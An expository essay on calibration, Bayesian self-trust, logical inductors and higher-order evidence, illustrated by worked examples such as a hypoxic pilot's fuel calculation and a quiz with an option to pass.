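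A reasoner that is confident in each of its judgments can doubt them as a group only to a limited extent. Suppose it has a credence above 0.99 in each of a thousand claims. The number of false claims it expects is the sum of the probabilities it gives to each being false, which is less than ten. So it can't expect fifty to be false, even if it got fifty out of a thousand wrong last year. But it can think there is a 15% chance that fifty are false, perhaps because someone has been feeding it bad information, as long as it expects very few errors otherwise.

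Andy Egan and Adam Elga concluded in 2005 that a person with evidence of being an anti-expert should change their first-order belief and not believe they are one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the person without a reason for the change. Egan and Elga answer that the person can believe they *were* an anti-expert. But a past fault is a reason to change a present belief only if the present belief has the same fault.

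### Certain of being calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved a more general result about forecasters who find out whether they were right. Each day, a coherent forecaster uses everything it has learned so far to give a probability of rain for the next day, then sees whether it rains. Dawid proved that the forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. For example, it is certain that if it forecasts a 30% chance of rain on infinitely many days, the proportion of those days with rain will approach 30%.

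The certainty also extends to other ways of choosing days. One could pick only Mondays, or only days that follow rain, and the forecaster would still be certain that the proportion of rainy days will approach its average forecast. The only condition is that the choice can't depend on that day's weather, since picking only dry days would make any forecaster look bad. The main idea of the proof is simple:

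1. Count the forecaster's error as the forecast subtracted from 1 if it rains, and subtracted from 0 if it doesn't.
2. If the forecast is 30%, the forecaster gives a 30% probability to an error of 0.7 and a 70% probability to an error of −0.3. These average out to zero.
3. The forecast already takes past errors into account, so they give the forecaster no reason to expect its next error to be in one direction.
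4. The errors therefore tend to cancel out, like wins and losses in a fair game. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the average error over 10,000 chosen days has a standard deviation of at most 0.005, and this shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows.

Feedback is essential. Suppose someone estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and many other quantities without being told any answers. They may suspect that they tend to guess low. If they then learn that 80% of the true values were above their estimates, they can coherently raise the others. A forecaster who gets daily feedback should already have made any such adjustment.

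Dawid illustrates this with a forecaster that each day names a temperature it thinks the next day's maximum in Denver is equally likely to be above or below. To the forecaster, each day is like a fair coin toss, whatever has happened before. If the maximum is above the named temperature on 80% of days for years, the forecaster must attribute this to extraordinary luck. It may well have been raising its estimates all along, but each time it was sure it had raised them by the right amount.

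The forecaster's certainty of being calibrated therefore doesn't depend on how good its forecasts are. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so they are certain of being calibrated, but in most places the weather would show within a week that they are not. Their self-assessment, like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge, would have been favourable whether or not it was correct.

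Dawid found it disturbing that coherent forecasters must give probability zero to being badly calibrated in the long run, since forecasters often do turn out to be badly calibrated. He thought people should treat their own credences like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which they use while it seems to work and change when its record is poor. He admitted that this is incoherent, because a forecaster who gives rain a 30% probability, knowing their whole record, can't also use that record to conclude that the probability is 20%. He also had no guarantee that incoherent forecasters would do any better.

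Kadane replied that a coherent forecaster would have decided in advance how to respond to every possible record, including a terrible one, and so would have nothing to reconsider. He also pointed out that no human could do this, since it would mean anticipating every future observation and scientific discovery. If so, people can doubt their calibration in a way the ideal forecaster cannot, because their credences were never complete.

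### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid wondered whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated however the weather turned out, so that its confidence was always deserved. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that this is impossible. He imagined that the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For instance, a forecast of 30% might make the real chance 80%.

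In a simpler version, which doesn't involve chance, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Such a sequence of weather can be constructed for any rule that produces a definite forecast from the past, whether or not the rule is coherent.

On each day of this weather, a coherent forecaster gives what actually happens a probability of at most one half. So before the first day, it gave the first ten days a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

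Opponents in a game and traders in a market, unlike the weather, respond to what they think others will predict. A forecaster facing them might therefore be certain that it is well calibrated and still be persistently wrong.

### The charge of arrogance

According to a set of related theorems, Bayesians are certain that their credences will converge on the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Gordon Belot (2013) argues that this certainty counts against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality.

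Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence eventually settles into a repeating pattern. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot calls the reasoner open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would raise its credence in a repeating pattern to at least one half, and others would lower it below one half. One can confuse an open-minded reasoner as follows:

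1. Show it digits that raise its credence to at least one half.
2. Show it digits that lower its credence below one half.
3. Go back to the first step, and continue forever.

The reasoner will change its mind infinitely often, even though it was certain before seeing any digits that it would settle on an answer. Belot also proves that sequences like this are typical in a certain mathematical sense. Roughly, if two people take turns adding as many digits as they like, one of them can make sure that the reasoner never settles, whatever the other adds. A Bayesian is therefore as confident of solving this problem as of finding the bias of a coin, though the coin problem is far easier. Belot thinks a rational person should be allowed to have doubts.

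Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Bayesians can have doubts if they give up one rule of probability, countable additivity. Under this rule, if the possibilities on an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, I could be certain that you are thinking of a whole number while giving each particular number a probability of zero. The convergence theorems need the rule, so a reasoner who rejects it can coherently think that it might never find the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) questions whether such credences should be called modest. A reasoner who has them thinks that its evidence may lead it away from the truth, and plans to follow the evidence anyway.

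Others reject Belot's standard of what is typical. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that it would itself require extreme opinions. In a sequence of coin tosses that is typical in Belot's sense, the proportion of heads never settles down, and hardly anyone would want to be sure of that in advance. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the problem mostly disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations, which is all anyone will ever have.

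These replies make the certainty look less arrogant, but they don't make it informative, because the person who expects rain on odd-numbered days could give all of them too.

### Becoming calibrated without a theory

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way to make forecasts that are almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. *Calibeating* calls the result "classic and surprising". It doesn't contradict Oakes, because the forecaster chooses some of its forecasts at random.

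A simplified version of the method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than it forecast. For instance, if it has forecast 30% on a hundred days and it rained on 36 of them, the tally is +6. Each day it does the following:

1. If the tally for some forecast is exactly zero, it uses that forecast.
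2. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. There must be such a pair, because a forecast of 0% can only have had too much rain and a forecast of 100% can only have had too little.
3. It picks one of the two at random, and is more likely to pick the one with the smaller error.

Suppose the tally is +6 for 30% and −3 for 40%. The forecaster picks 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. Rain would make the error at 30% worse and the error at 40% better, while a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel whether or not it rains, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days. A small error remains because the forecasts are ten percentage points apart. A finer scale can make this error as small as one likes.

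Even an opponent who controls the weather and knows the method can't defeat it, provided they have to choose the weather before they see the forecast. If they could see the forecast first, they could use the same trick as before.

This forecaster has only a tally of its past errors, with no theory of the weather and no belief about whether it is calibrated. Someone who is certain that it rains on odd-numbered days has a complete theory of the weather but is much worse calibrated. So believing oneself calibrated is neither necessary nor sufficient for being calibrated.

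But calibration is a weak form of reliability. Dawid notes that a forecaster could achieve it by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day. The table compares three forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The calibration score, as *Calibeating* defines it, is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The last column gives the average squared distance between each forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better in both.

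| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who says 90% for rainy days and 10% for dry ones is slightly underconfident but far more useful. Dawid's stronger test, which checks calibration on chosen groups of days, would distinguish them. For example, it always rains on days that follow a dry day, but the first forecaster still says 50%.

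### Doubts about mathematics

So far, the reasoners have been uncertain only about the world. Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics, because a coherent reasoner must be at least as confident of a claim's logical consequences as of the claim itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit, even without having calculated it.

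The online post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* raises the possibility that a reasoner that can be uncertain about mathematics might be able to trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. In its example, a program considers replacing its theorem prover with a random guesser to save energy. The program should refuse because its theorem prover is usually right, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general prove that whatever it proves is true. The post suggests that the program could instead believe that it is calibrated, meaning that for every claim A and number p, A is true in a fraction p of the cases in which the program has credence p in A.

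This is still too strong. If p is 1, the program is certain that everything it is certain of is true, and Löb's argument seems to apply again. One question in the post is whether allowing a 1% error would help, and one suggestion in the discussion is that the program should never be completely certain of anything.

If a reasoner can think about self-referential sentences, full self-knowledge also leaves it with no coherent credence in some of them. Let L be the sentence "My credence in L is below one half." If the reasoner's credence in L is below one half, it knows this and is certain that L is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is one half or more, it knows this and is certain that L is false, so its credence should be 0.

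In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues avoided this problem by making self-knowledge slightly imprecise. Under their reflection principle, if a reasoner's credence in a sentence is strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the reasoner is certain that it is between *a* and *b*:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

They proved that some coherent set of credences satisfies this for every sentence in a language that can describe those credences. The credence in L has to be exactly one half. If it were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that it was between 0.3 and 0.45, and therefore certain that L was true, so its credence in L would be 1 rather than 0.4. At exactly one half, the reasoner is certain that its credence is within any range around one half, however narrow, such as 0.499 to 0.501, but it can't tell whether its credence is below one half.

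This gives a reasoner almost complete knowledge of what its credences are, but no reason to think they are accurate. No program could compute these credences, because they respect every logical relation between sentences.

### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that can, in principle, assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them over time. It treats the program's credences as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents means a credence of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover produces proofs one at a time.

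Imaginary traders buy and sell these shares, each following a strategy that a reasonably fast program could carry out. A trader exploits the reasoner's prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices. If it kept giving a low price to a kind of sentence that always turned out to be provable, a trader could exploit it by buying those shares and waiting for the proofs. So the reasoner must learn the pattern and give such sentences high prices, often long before the theorem prover proves them.

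Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by having a program simulate a growing collection of traders. Each day the program searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist as long as small changes in price lead to small changes in what the traders buy and sell.

A logical inductor learns what its own credences are, with errors that shrink towards zero. It also handles a daily version of L, such as "Today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents." A price clearly below 80 cents would make the sentence true, so traders would buy it, and a price clearly above would make it false, so they would sell it. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on.

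These sentences are much like the weather that makes any forecaster fail, since each is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents. The reasoner isn't random, so strictly speaking it fails too. If someone separated the sentences priced just below 80 cents from those priced just above, every sentence in the first group would be true and every one in the second would be false. But the traders can't react so sharply to a tiny difference in price, so the reasoner doesn't have to pass that test.

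### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later credences. Let T be 1 if a sentence φ is true and 0 if it is false. Let C measure whether the reasoner's credence in φ on some later day is above a number p. C is 0 if the later credence is p or less, rises steadily to 1 over a narrow range above p, and stays at 1 beyond that. Write Eₙ for the value that the reasoner expects a quantity to have, judging on day n. The theorem is then:

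Eₙ(T × C) ≳ p × Eₙ(C)

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem covers any series of sentences, one for each day, that a fast enough program can write down. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give a rough translation:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the reasoner learns that it will later be more than 95% confident of a sentence, it becomes at least about 95% confident now, even if the sentence had seemed unlikely. This is close to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, but it applies to a reasoner that changes its mind by thinking as well as by observing.

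The reason is roughly that distrust would cost the reasoner money. Suppose the reasoner offers to sell a share in φ for 60 cents, with a refund if the share's later price is 90 cents or less. A trader could buy the share, then either get the refund or resell the share for more than 90 cents. If the reasoner kept making such offers, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

The theorem rules out a kind of self-distrust that a simpler requirement allows. The simpler requirement is that a reasoner's present credence match the average of the credences it expects to have later. A reasoner with 50% credence in a claim could meet this requirement and still expect to work out tomorrow whether the claim is true and then believe the opposite. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such a reasoner clearly wouldn't trust itself.

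The theorem is consistent with self-referential sentences because C rises gradually. Take the sentence "My later credence in this will be below one half", and let p be one half. If the later credence is above one half, the sentence is false, so T × C is always 0. If C jumped straight from 0 to 1 at one half, the reasoner might think there was a substantial chance that C would be 1. The right side would then be well above zero, and the theorem would fail. With a gradual rise, C will be nearly 0 even if the later credence is above one half, because that credence will be so close to one half. In effect, the reasoner trusts its later self except about differences too fine for it to use.

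None of this violates Löb's theorem, because the reasoner never has to be certain that its conclusions are true. A logical inductor that uses Peano arithmetic also gains some trust in those axioms. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast the limit grows from day to day, the reasoner becomes confident that no proof within it leads to a contradiction. But it never becomes certain that the axioms are free of contradiction in proofs of every length.

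A logical inductor's trust in itself comes with some guarantee that it is deserved, unlike the certainty of Dawid's forecaster. Coherence makes that forecaster trust itself even if it is always wrong about the weather. A logical inductor trusts itself for the same reason it learns to recognise theorems: traders could otherwise exploit it. They could also exploit a program that kept making easily detectable mistakes, so such a program would not be a logical inductor.

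The guarantee applies only in the long run, however. The theorem sets no limit on how many days the trust takes to develop, and a logical inductor may have absurd credences for the first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related result, that no program can calculate in general how long the price of a provable sentence will take to settle near $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which its price would always be above 99 cents if it were provable, and likewise for 99.9 cents and every higher threshold. One could then find out whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof and watching the prices. If the sentence was provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If not, its price would at some point be below one of the thresholds after the relevant day, because the prices of unprovable sentences don't approach $1. But no program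 can decide this for every sentence, so no program can calculate these days.

The construction is also far too slow to run on anything useful, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It doesn't direct its computation toward particular questions, and its guarantees take effect too late for anyone to use them.

Mathematicians often get good estimates much faster by assuming that two things are unrelated until they see a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to turn this habit into a precise method, but they knew of no method that met all their conditions. One of their examples shows how such an estimate can go wrong. About 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N are prime. If *x* and *x* + 1 were prime independently, there would be infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, with probability 1. But one of any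 two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculation allowed for chance variation in where the primes fall, but not for the possibility that the person doing it had missed a connection between the two numbers.

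## Responding to evidence that one's reasoning is impaired

People often learn that they may have reasoned badly without learning where they went wrong. *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (Christensen 2016) lists some common ways this happens, such as realising that one is short of sleep or oxygen, has been drinking, or is likely to share a widespread bias. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it is about how well someone has reasoned.

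### The pilot's problem

The standard example, originally Adam Elga's, is about a pilot. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges and maps, does the arithmetic, and correctly concludes that the readings make it 99% likely that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying so high that she may well have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while people still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this sort of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

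Whether Aisha has hypoxia doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, and her readings still make it 99% likely that she will get there. Yet it would be reckless for her to head out over the Pacific. So it seems that she should become much less confident that she has enough fuel, even though she has learned nothing new about the fuel itself.

Ordinary evidence doesn't raise this problem. As Christensen notes in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), an updated weather forecast may change someone's mind about tomorrow without suggesting that they were irrational before they saw it. Lasonen-Aarnio points out in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013) that evidence of hypoxia is retrospective, because it gives Aisha a reason to think that her belief was never justified. It also affects only her, so a colleague on the ground who had drawn the same conclusion from the same readings would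 have no reason to give it up.

### Matching confidence to reliability

Perhaps Aisha should treat her conclusion like a thermometer reading. Roger White formulated a rule for this in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), but also raised doubts about it. Under this rule, if someone draws a conclusion from some evidence, their credence in it should equal their expected reliability on the question, judged without relying on the reasoning in doubt. This view is called calibrationism. Aisha's expected reliability is 50%, so on this view her credence that she has enough fuel should also be 50%.

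The rule has to allow for how confident a person was beforehand. If Aisha was 80% confident of having enough fuel before she did the calculation, and the calculation was no better than a coin toss, she should go back to 80%.

Calibrationists disagree about whether the original evidence should still count. Suppose Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence. Anton reasons correctly, and Ana reaches the opposite conclusion. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under White's rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Ana ends up as rational as Anton despite her mistake. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz's *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015) proposes instead that both should be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence favours it.

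The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Ana can't follow Sliwa and Horowitz's rule, because she thinks the evidence favours her own conclusion. Their rule may be a good standard for judging what Ana believes, but she could use only White's rule in the cockpit.

### Following the readings anyway

Some philosophers think that Aisha should stay confident. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is easiest to follow if the readings logically guarantee that there is enough fuel, rather than just making it likely. They still guarantee it after Aisha notices her altitude. If people should believe whatever their evidence guarantees, she should still believe that she has enough fuel. Saying that she should suspend judgment would then mean that rationality requires her to break one of its rules.

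One could add an exception to a rule of reasoning for people who have evidence that they have reasoned badly, but they could then get evidence that they had misapplied the revised rule. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines a drug that makes people likely to make mistakes when they update their credences on new evidence. If they should always update by the same rule, they should do so when they learn about the drug, but then they have reason to distrust the result. A further rule for deciding between rules would have the same problem. Some rule has to be immune to being overridden by such evidence, and Lasonen-Aarnio asks why the original rule couldn't be. She concludes that a belief can be rational even if the person has strong evidence that it is not.

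Christensen accepts the conflict and thinks Aisha's most rational response is to lose confidence, even though this violates an ideal of rationality. One can also accept that a reasoner must follow some rules without question, as Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise suggests, but deny that this applies to fuel arithmetic at high altitude.

Michael Titelbaum defends the stronger view that Aisha should also remain sure that her readings support her conclusion. He assumes that it is irrational to believe something while thinking that the belief is irrational. He argues from this that a rational person can never be mistaken about what rationality requires in their situation.

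Dismissing evidence that one's reasoning is impaired looks dogmatic. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, describes Miss Modest, who has excellent evidence that she is more intelligent than average. She then reads that most people overrate their own intelligence. If she doesn't become any less confident, she is in effect assuming, without independent reason, that she lacks a bias most people have.

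### Letting the two levels disagree

Lasonen-Aarnio, Williamson and others avoid this kind of dogmatism by allowing Aisha to be confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her readings support that conclusion. Each attitude then fits the evidence on its own subject. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will.

Horowitz objects that it would license absurd reasoning and bets. Suppose Aisha is 99% confident that she has enough fuel but only 50% confident that the readings support this. She should then be willing to pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is enough fuel, but only 50 cents for one that pays $1 if the readings support this. Yet readings like these point to the right answer 99% of the time, so the two tickets should almost always pay out together. For her prices to make sense, she would have to think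 there was at least a 49% chance that the readings pointed to the wrong answer and she had reached the right one by misreading them.

In that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Horowitz's argument, she would be lucky to have hypoxia. After enough flights, she could also count each of her conclusions as true, as Roxanne does with her fuel gauge's readings, and infer from her excellent record that altitude doesn't affect her.

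Milder disagreements between levels can still be reasonable. Suppose Chloe looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand is at 20. Given how well she can see, she should be 60% confident of the hand's true position and 20% confident of each position next to it. So she should be 60% confident that it is at 20. But she also thinks there is a 40% chance that it is at 19 or 21, and in either case her credence in 20 should have been only 20%. On average, then, she expects the right credence to be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, which is below her actual 60%.

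She would be mistaken to lower her credence to 44%. If she found out that the right credence was 60%, she would know that the hand was at 20 and should become certain of it, whereas if she found out that it was 20%, she would know that the hand was somewhere else. Aisha's case is different, because finding out what her readings support would only tell her what to expect. *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), also by Christensen, argues along these lines that akrasia is sometimes rational, and that the problem in typical cases is something other than the akrasia itself.

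### Setting the doubtful reasoning aside

Calibrationists need to say what Aisha may rely on when she estimates her reliability. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, uses the example of Alicia, who learns two things from a trustworthy source: (A) exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and (B) if Kayla wasn't born in May, then Layla and Lola both were. She correctly infers (P) that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and is 99% confident of it. Then she finds out that someone has slipped her a drug. People who take it feel clear-headed, but 30% of their confident conclusions in this sort of problem are wrong. She should not reason like this:

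1. A and B are true, so P is true.
2. I concluded that P is true.
3. So the drug hasn't affected me.

Her estimate has to be independent of the reasoning that the drug may have impaired. It should be the probability that P is true given that someone on this drug confidently inferred it, which is about 70%.

This is hard to turn into a general principle. A rule that people should ignore the evidence they reasoned from would exclude too much. Suppose two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. One knows that the other is bad at sums with 7s in them, and the bill has three 7s. She should be able to take the 7s into account, even though the figures on the bill are the evidence she reasoned from.

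A rule to ignore only one's own reasoning would let Alicia remain nearly certain of P, because she would still have A and B, which guarantee P.

Christensen therefore proposes that people set aside the direct support their evidence gives to a conclusion, but keep the facts about how they reached it. In another of his examples, a doctor, Freny, uses a blood test to rule out two diseases, one by simple reasoning and the other by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that affects only statistical reasoning. Under Christensen's proposal, she can stay confident that she was right to rule out the first disease, because she knows she did so by reasoning that the drug doesn't affect.

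This doesn't settle every case. Suppose Isaac loathes his country's president and is sure that the man is a habitual liar. Isaac realises that his loathing may distort his judgment, but it may also distort his estimate of how distorted his judgment is. Christensen is not sure where such doubts stop, and has no clear idea what people should believe if a drug also affected their ability to allow for its effects.

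### Why Bayesian updating ignores the warning

In standard Bayesian theory, Aisha should ignore the warning. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, explains why. Let L be the claim that there is enough fuel, E the readings, and H the warning about hypoxia. Before take-off, an ideal Bayesian already has a credence in L for any readings she might see. The later state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel a given set of readings indicates, so:

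P(L | E) = P(L | E and H) = 0.99

If she updates by conditionalisation, her credence in L will be 0.99 whether or not she gets the warning.

Bayesians have no such trouble with doubts about eyesight. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a wall is red and becomes much more confident when she sees it. She then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance. Her earlier credences can allow for this:

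P(red | looks red) = high

P(red | looks red, and her colour vision is no better than chance) = 0.5

This works because the wall's looking red to her is like an instrument reading, whose value as evidence depends on how good the instrument is. Aisha could try to treat her arithmetic the same way. Her evidence would then include the fact that she *judged* that the readings support L. The warning would bring her back to 50% only if, before making that judgment, she was 50% confident that the readings support L. But if her credence in L should reflect what she thinks the readings support, then the readings alone should leave her 50% confident of L, which means they support neither L nor its opposite. If Aisha follows this argument, she will realise this and can't go on to judge that they support L.

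Schoenfield thinks the theory uses "rational" both for what the arithmetic is trying to discover and for how to use the arithmetic. She sketches an alternative that distinguishes what a person would say at once from what they would say after thinking. Before calculating, Aisha would say at once that she has no idea whether such readings mean enough fuel, though she would work it out correctly if she thought about it on the ground. She learns from the calculation what she thinks on reflection. The warning then removes her reason to trust that result, so by ordinary updating the credence she would report at once returns to 50%.

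This seems right for real pilots. Someone who already knew what every possible set of readings implied wouldn't need to calculate, so hypoxia couldn't make her miscalculate.

In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguished the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave at 10:30 but are always late, you may do better by planning to leave at 10. Similarly, "believe what the readings support" is an excellent plan to follow, but pilots with hypoxia who make that plan won't follow it perfectly. Horowitz objects that the best plan to make might include eating a sandwich before thinking. Her objection counts against using such plans to define what evidence supports, but not against using them to advise pilots.

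### Recalibrating without end

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has a rule for correcting one's confidence by one's track record. Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), gives the example of an eyewitness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Let q be the claim about John, x her present credence in it, and y the objective probability of q when she has that credence. The rule is:

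P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x, and q has probability y when P_old(q) = x) = y

Under Roush's rule, a witness who is 95% confident should become 70% confident if witnesses with that much confidence are right 70% of the time. Roush derives the rule from the widely accepted idea that people's credences should match what they take the objective probabilities to be. Roush has to assume that the witness isn't perfectly certain of her own credence, since a coherent reasoner with perfect self-knowledge would have to keep her original credence.

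The correction can also raise confidence, if someone learns that they tend to be underconfident. The evidence still matters, because the size of the correction depends on how confident the evidence first made the person. Ana could follow this rule, unlike Sliwa and Horowitz's. The main practical difficulty is that nobody has a long track record on exactly the question at hand, so people have to estimate y from similar cases.

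Once the witness has corrected her credence, it might seem that she should correct it again. Suppose witnesses who are 70% confident are right 60% of the time, and those who are 60% confident are right 55% of the time. She could go from 95% to 70%, then 60%, then 55%, until she had almost no opinion.

This would be a mistake, because Roush requires the estimate of reliability to include everything the witness knows about her own faculties. The 70% already allows for her overconfidence, so the figures for witnesses who start out 70% confident don't apply to it. She would need new information to revise it again, such as evidence that she exaggerates her own faults.

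Being unsure of the estimate doesn't restart the process either. If she thinks 60% and 80% are equally likely, her expected reliability is still 70%. Isaac can use the rule too, if he knows roughly how much his loathing inflates his opinion of his judgment. If he has no idea, he should probably ask someone who doesn't care about the president.

### When it pays to heed a warning

Suppose that Aisha's conclusions about fuel are right 99% of the time when she has normal oxygen and 60% of the time when she doesn't. Before calculating, she thinks there is a 50% chance that she has enough fuel. She concludes that she does, and then an alarm warns that her oxygen is low. If half of such warnings are correct, her expected reliability is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795.

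Whether she should heed the warning depends on the costs. Suppose she is flying over farmland, where stopping to refuel costs $5,000 and a forced landing from running out of fuel costs $100,000. If she heeds the warning, she always pays $5,000. If she ignores it, her average cost depends on what share of warnings are false.

| Share of warnings that are false | Chance that her conclusion is right | Average cost of ignoring a warning | Cost of heeding it |
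|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| 50% | 0.795 | $20,500 | $5,000 |
| 80% | 0.912 | $8,800 | $5,000 |
| 90% | 0.951 | $4,900 | $5,000 |
| 100% | 0.99 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

If a share f of warnings are false, the chance that she is wrong is 0.40 − 0.39f. Heeding warnings does more harm than good once this chance falls below 5%, which happens when f is above about 0.897. With this threshold, heeding warnings is worthwhile even if almost nine in ten are false.

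The warning should change Aisha's decision only if a forced landing would cost between $12,500 and $500,000. Above that range, she should refuel even with normal oxygen, because a 1% chance of error would already be too high. Below it, she should fly on even if she knows she is short of oxygen.

Even a good alarm can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose pilots are short of oxygen on 1 flight in 200, and an alarm always detects this but also goes off on 5% of normal flights. Then about 91% of its warnings are false, and heeding them does slightly more harm than good. People who constantly doubt their own judgment may have a similar problem. Roush cites research finding that they tend to be anxious, indecisive and easily swayed by others, though no less intelligent.

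A cheap check can be better than either policy. If half of the warnings were false and a fingertip oximeter could show for certain whether Aisha was short of oxygen, she could fly on when her oxygen was normal and refuel when it wasn't. Her average cost would be $3,000 plus the cost of the check.

Two hypothetical pilots each make 1,000 flights on which they conclude that they have enough fuel. Both are short of oxygen on 50 of the flights, and the alarm sounds on those and on 50 others. The first pilot knows that she is right 99% of the time with normal oxygen, but ignores the alarm. The second has never considered how reliable she is, but refuels whenever the alarm sounds. The first can expect about 30 forced landings, costing $2.95 million. The second can expect nine, which together with her 100 refueling stops cost $1.4 million.

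According to the KR principle, the second pilot doesn't know that she has enough fuel on an ordinary flight, because she doesn't know that her arithmetic is reliable. But on those flights she is right as often as the first pilot, so she can do without that knowledge as long as she responds to the alarm. She doesn't need to know how often the alarm is wrong either, provided that whoever designed it does. If it gave ten times as many false warnings, heeding its warnings would cost $3.2 million, which is more than the first pilot loses by ignoring them.

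## When monitoring oneself improves results in people and animals

Aisha's alarm gave her an outside reason to doubt her arithmetic. Without an alarm, people and animals have to rely on their own sense of how likely they are to be right. Psychologists call the monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition. They have measured how accurate it is and whether it improves decisions.

### What the option to pass is worth

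Suppose a quiz awards one point for a right answer, deducts two for a wrong one, and lets contestants pass for no points. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and one contestant gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. If she answers every question, she is right 70% of the time and averages 0.70 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.10 points per question.

With this scoring, answering a question raises her expected score if she has more than a two-thirds chance of getting it right. If she knows only that she is right 70% of the time, she will answer everything, as she would have done without knowing it. If she can also tell which questions are hard, she will pass on those, because she would lose an average of half a point on each. She will still average 0.70 points on the easy ones, so her overall average rises to 0.35. If the rules didn't allow passing, telling easy questions from hard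 ones wouldn't improve her score.

The value of each kind of self-knowledge also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average if she answers everything | Average if she knows only her overall accuracy | Average if she knows which questions are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 |

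If the penalty for a mistake is one point, answering never lowers her expected score, so she needs no self-knowledge. If the penalty is ten points, she should pass on every question, and she can work that out from her overall accuracy alone. Knowing which questions she is more likely to get right helps only when the penalty is between these extremes.

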